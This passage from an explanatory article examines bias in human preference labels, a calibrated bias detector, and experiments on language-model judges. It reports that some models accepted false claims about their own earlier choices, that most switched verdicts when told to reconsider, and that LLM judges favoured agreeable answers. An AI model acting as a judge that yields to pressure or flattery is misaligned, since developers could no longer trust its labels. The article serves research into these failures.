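The improvement is large, but it depends on the detector's accuracy. Assuming that all correct labels have the same β and all biased labels have the same β, when there are three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if the β of the correct labels is more than three times that of the biased labels. On the 21 types of bias where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

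The detector also needed some correct answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types of bias for which its scores tended to be backwards, and reversed the scores for those types. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k.

It is unclear what the human labels would add in this situation. After calibration, the detector identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, whereas only 25% of the simulated human labels were correct at the three-to-one ratio. A developer could have discarded those labels and trained on the detector's choices. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but comparing it with training on the detector's choices would be more informative. The method may be more useful when people have information the detector lacks and their biases are easy to recognise. But if a confident,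 false medical answer has misled a rater, the detector would probably need a way to identify the answer as false.

### Are language-model judges a way out?

If a language model can spot biased choices, developers might let it do all the labelling. Wu adapted the choice-blindness experiment to test whether fifteen models would stand by their choices as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly and falsely told it that it had preferred the other answer, and asked it to elaborate.

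Nine of the models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. People had let 91% of swaps pass, but the comparison is unfair because the models could still see their original answers in the conversation. When Wu had the models give their choices without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

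The models changed their answers much more often under pressure. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two others, for which a coding error had combined the pressure with a false account of the model's choice.

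The 91.4% is not an error rate for labels, because changing a verdict on a close pair can be reasonable and nobody argues with the judge in ordinary labelling. But a judge may respond to pressure in the text it is judging, such as a user's strongly stated opinion. That would fit Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that language-model judges favoured agreeable answers much more than people did.

Wu's models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date. Horter and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased of two answers 98% of the time without calibration on the smaller of their two datasets. However, questions like the one about Linda are textbook examples that a model has probably seen in training, and recognising them doesn't show that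 it would resist flattery or pressure.

Some of a judge's biases are easy to remove. Horter and colleagues showed their smaller detector each pair in both orders and combined the results, which cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first. Reversing the order doesn't remove a preference for agreeable answers, because the same answer is agreeable in either position.
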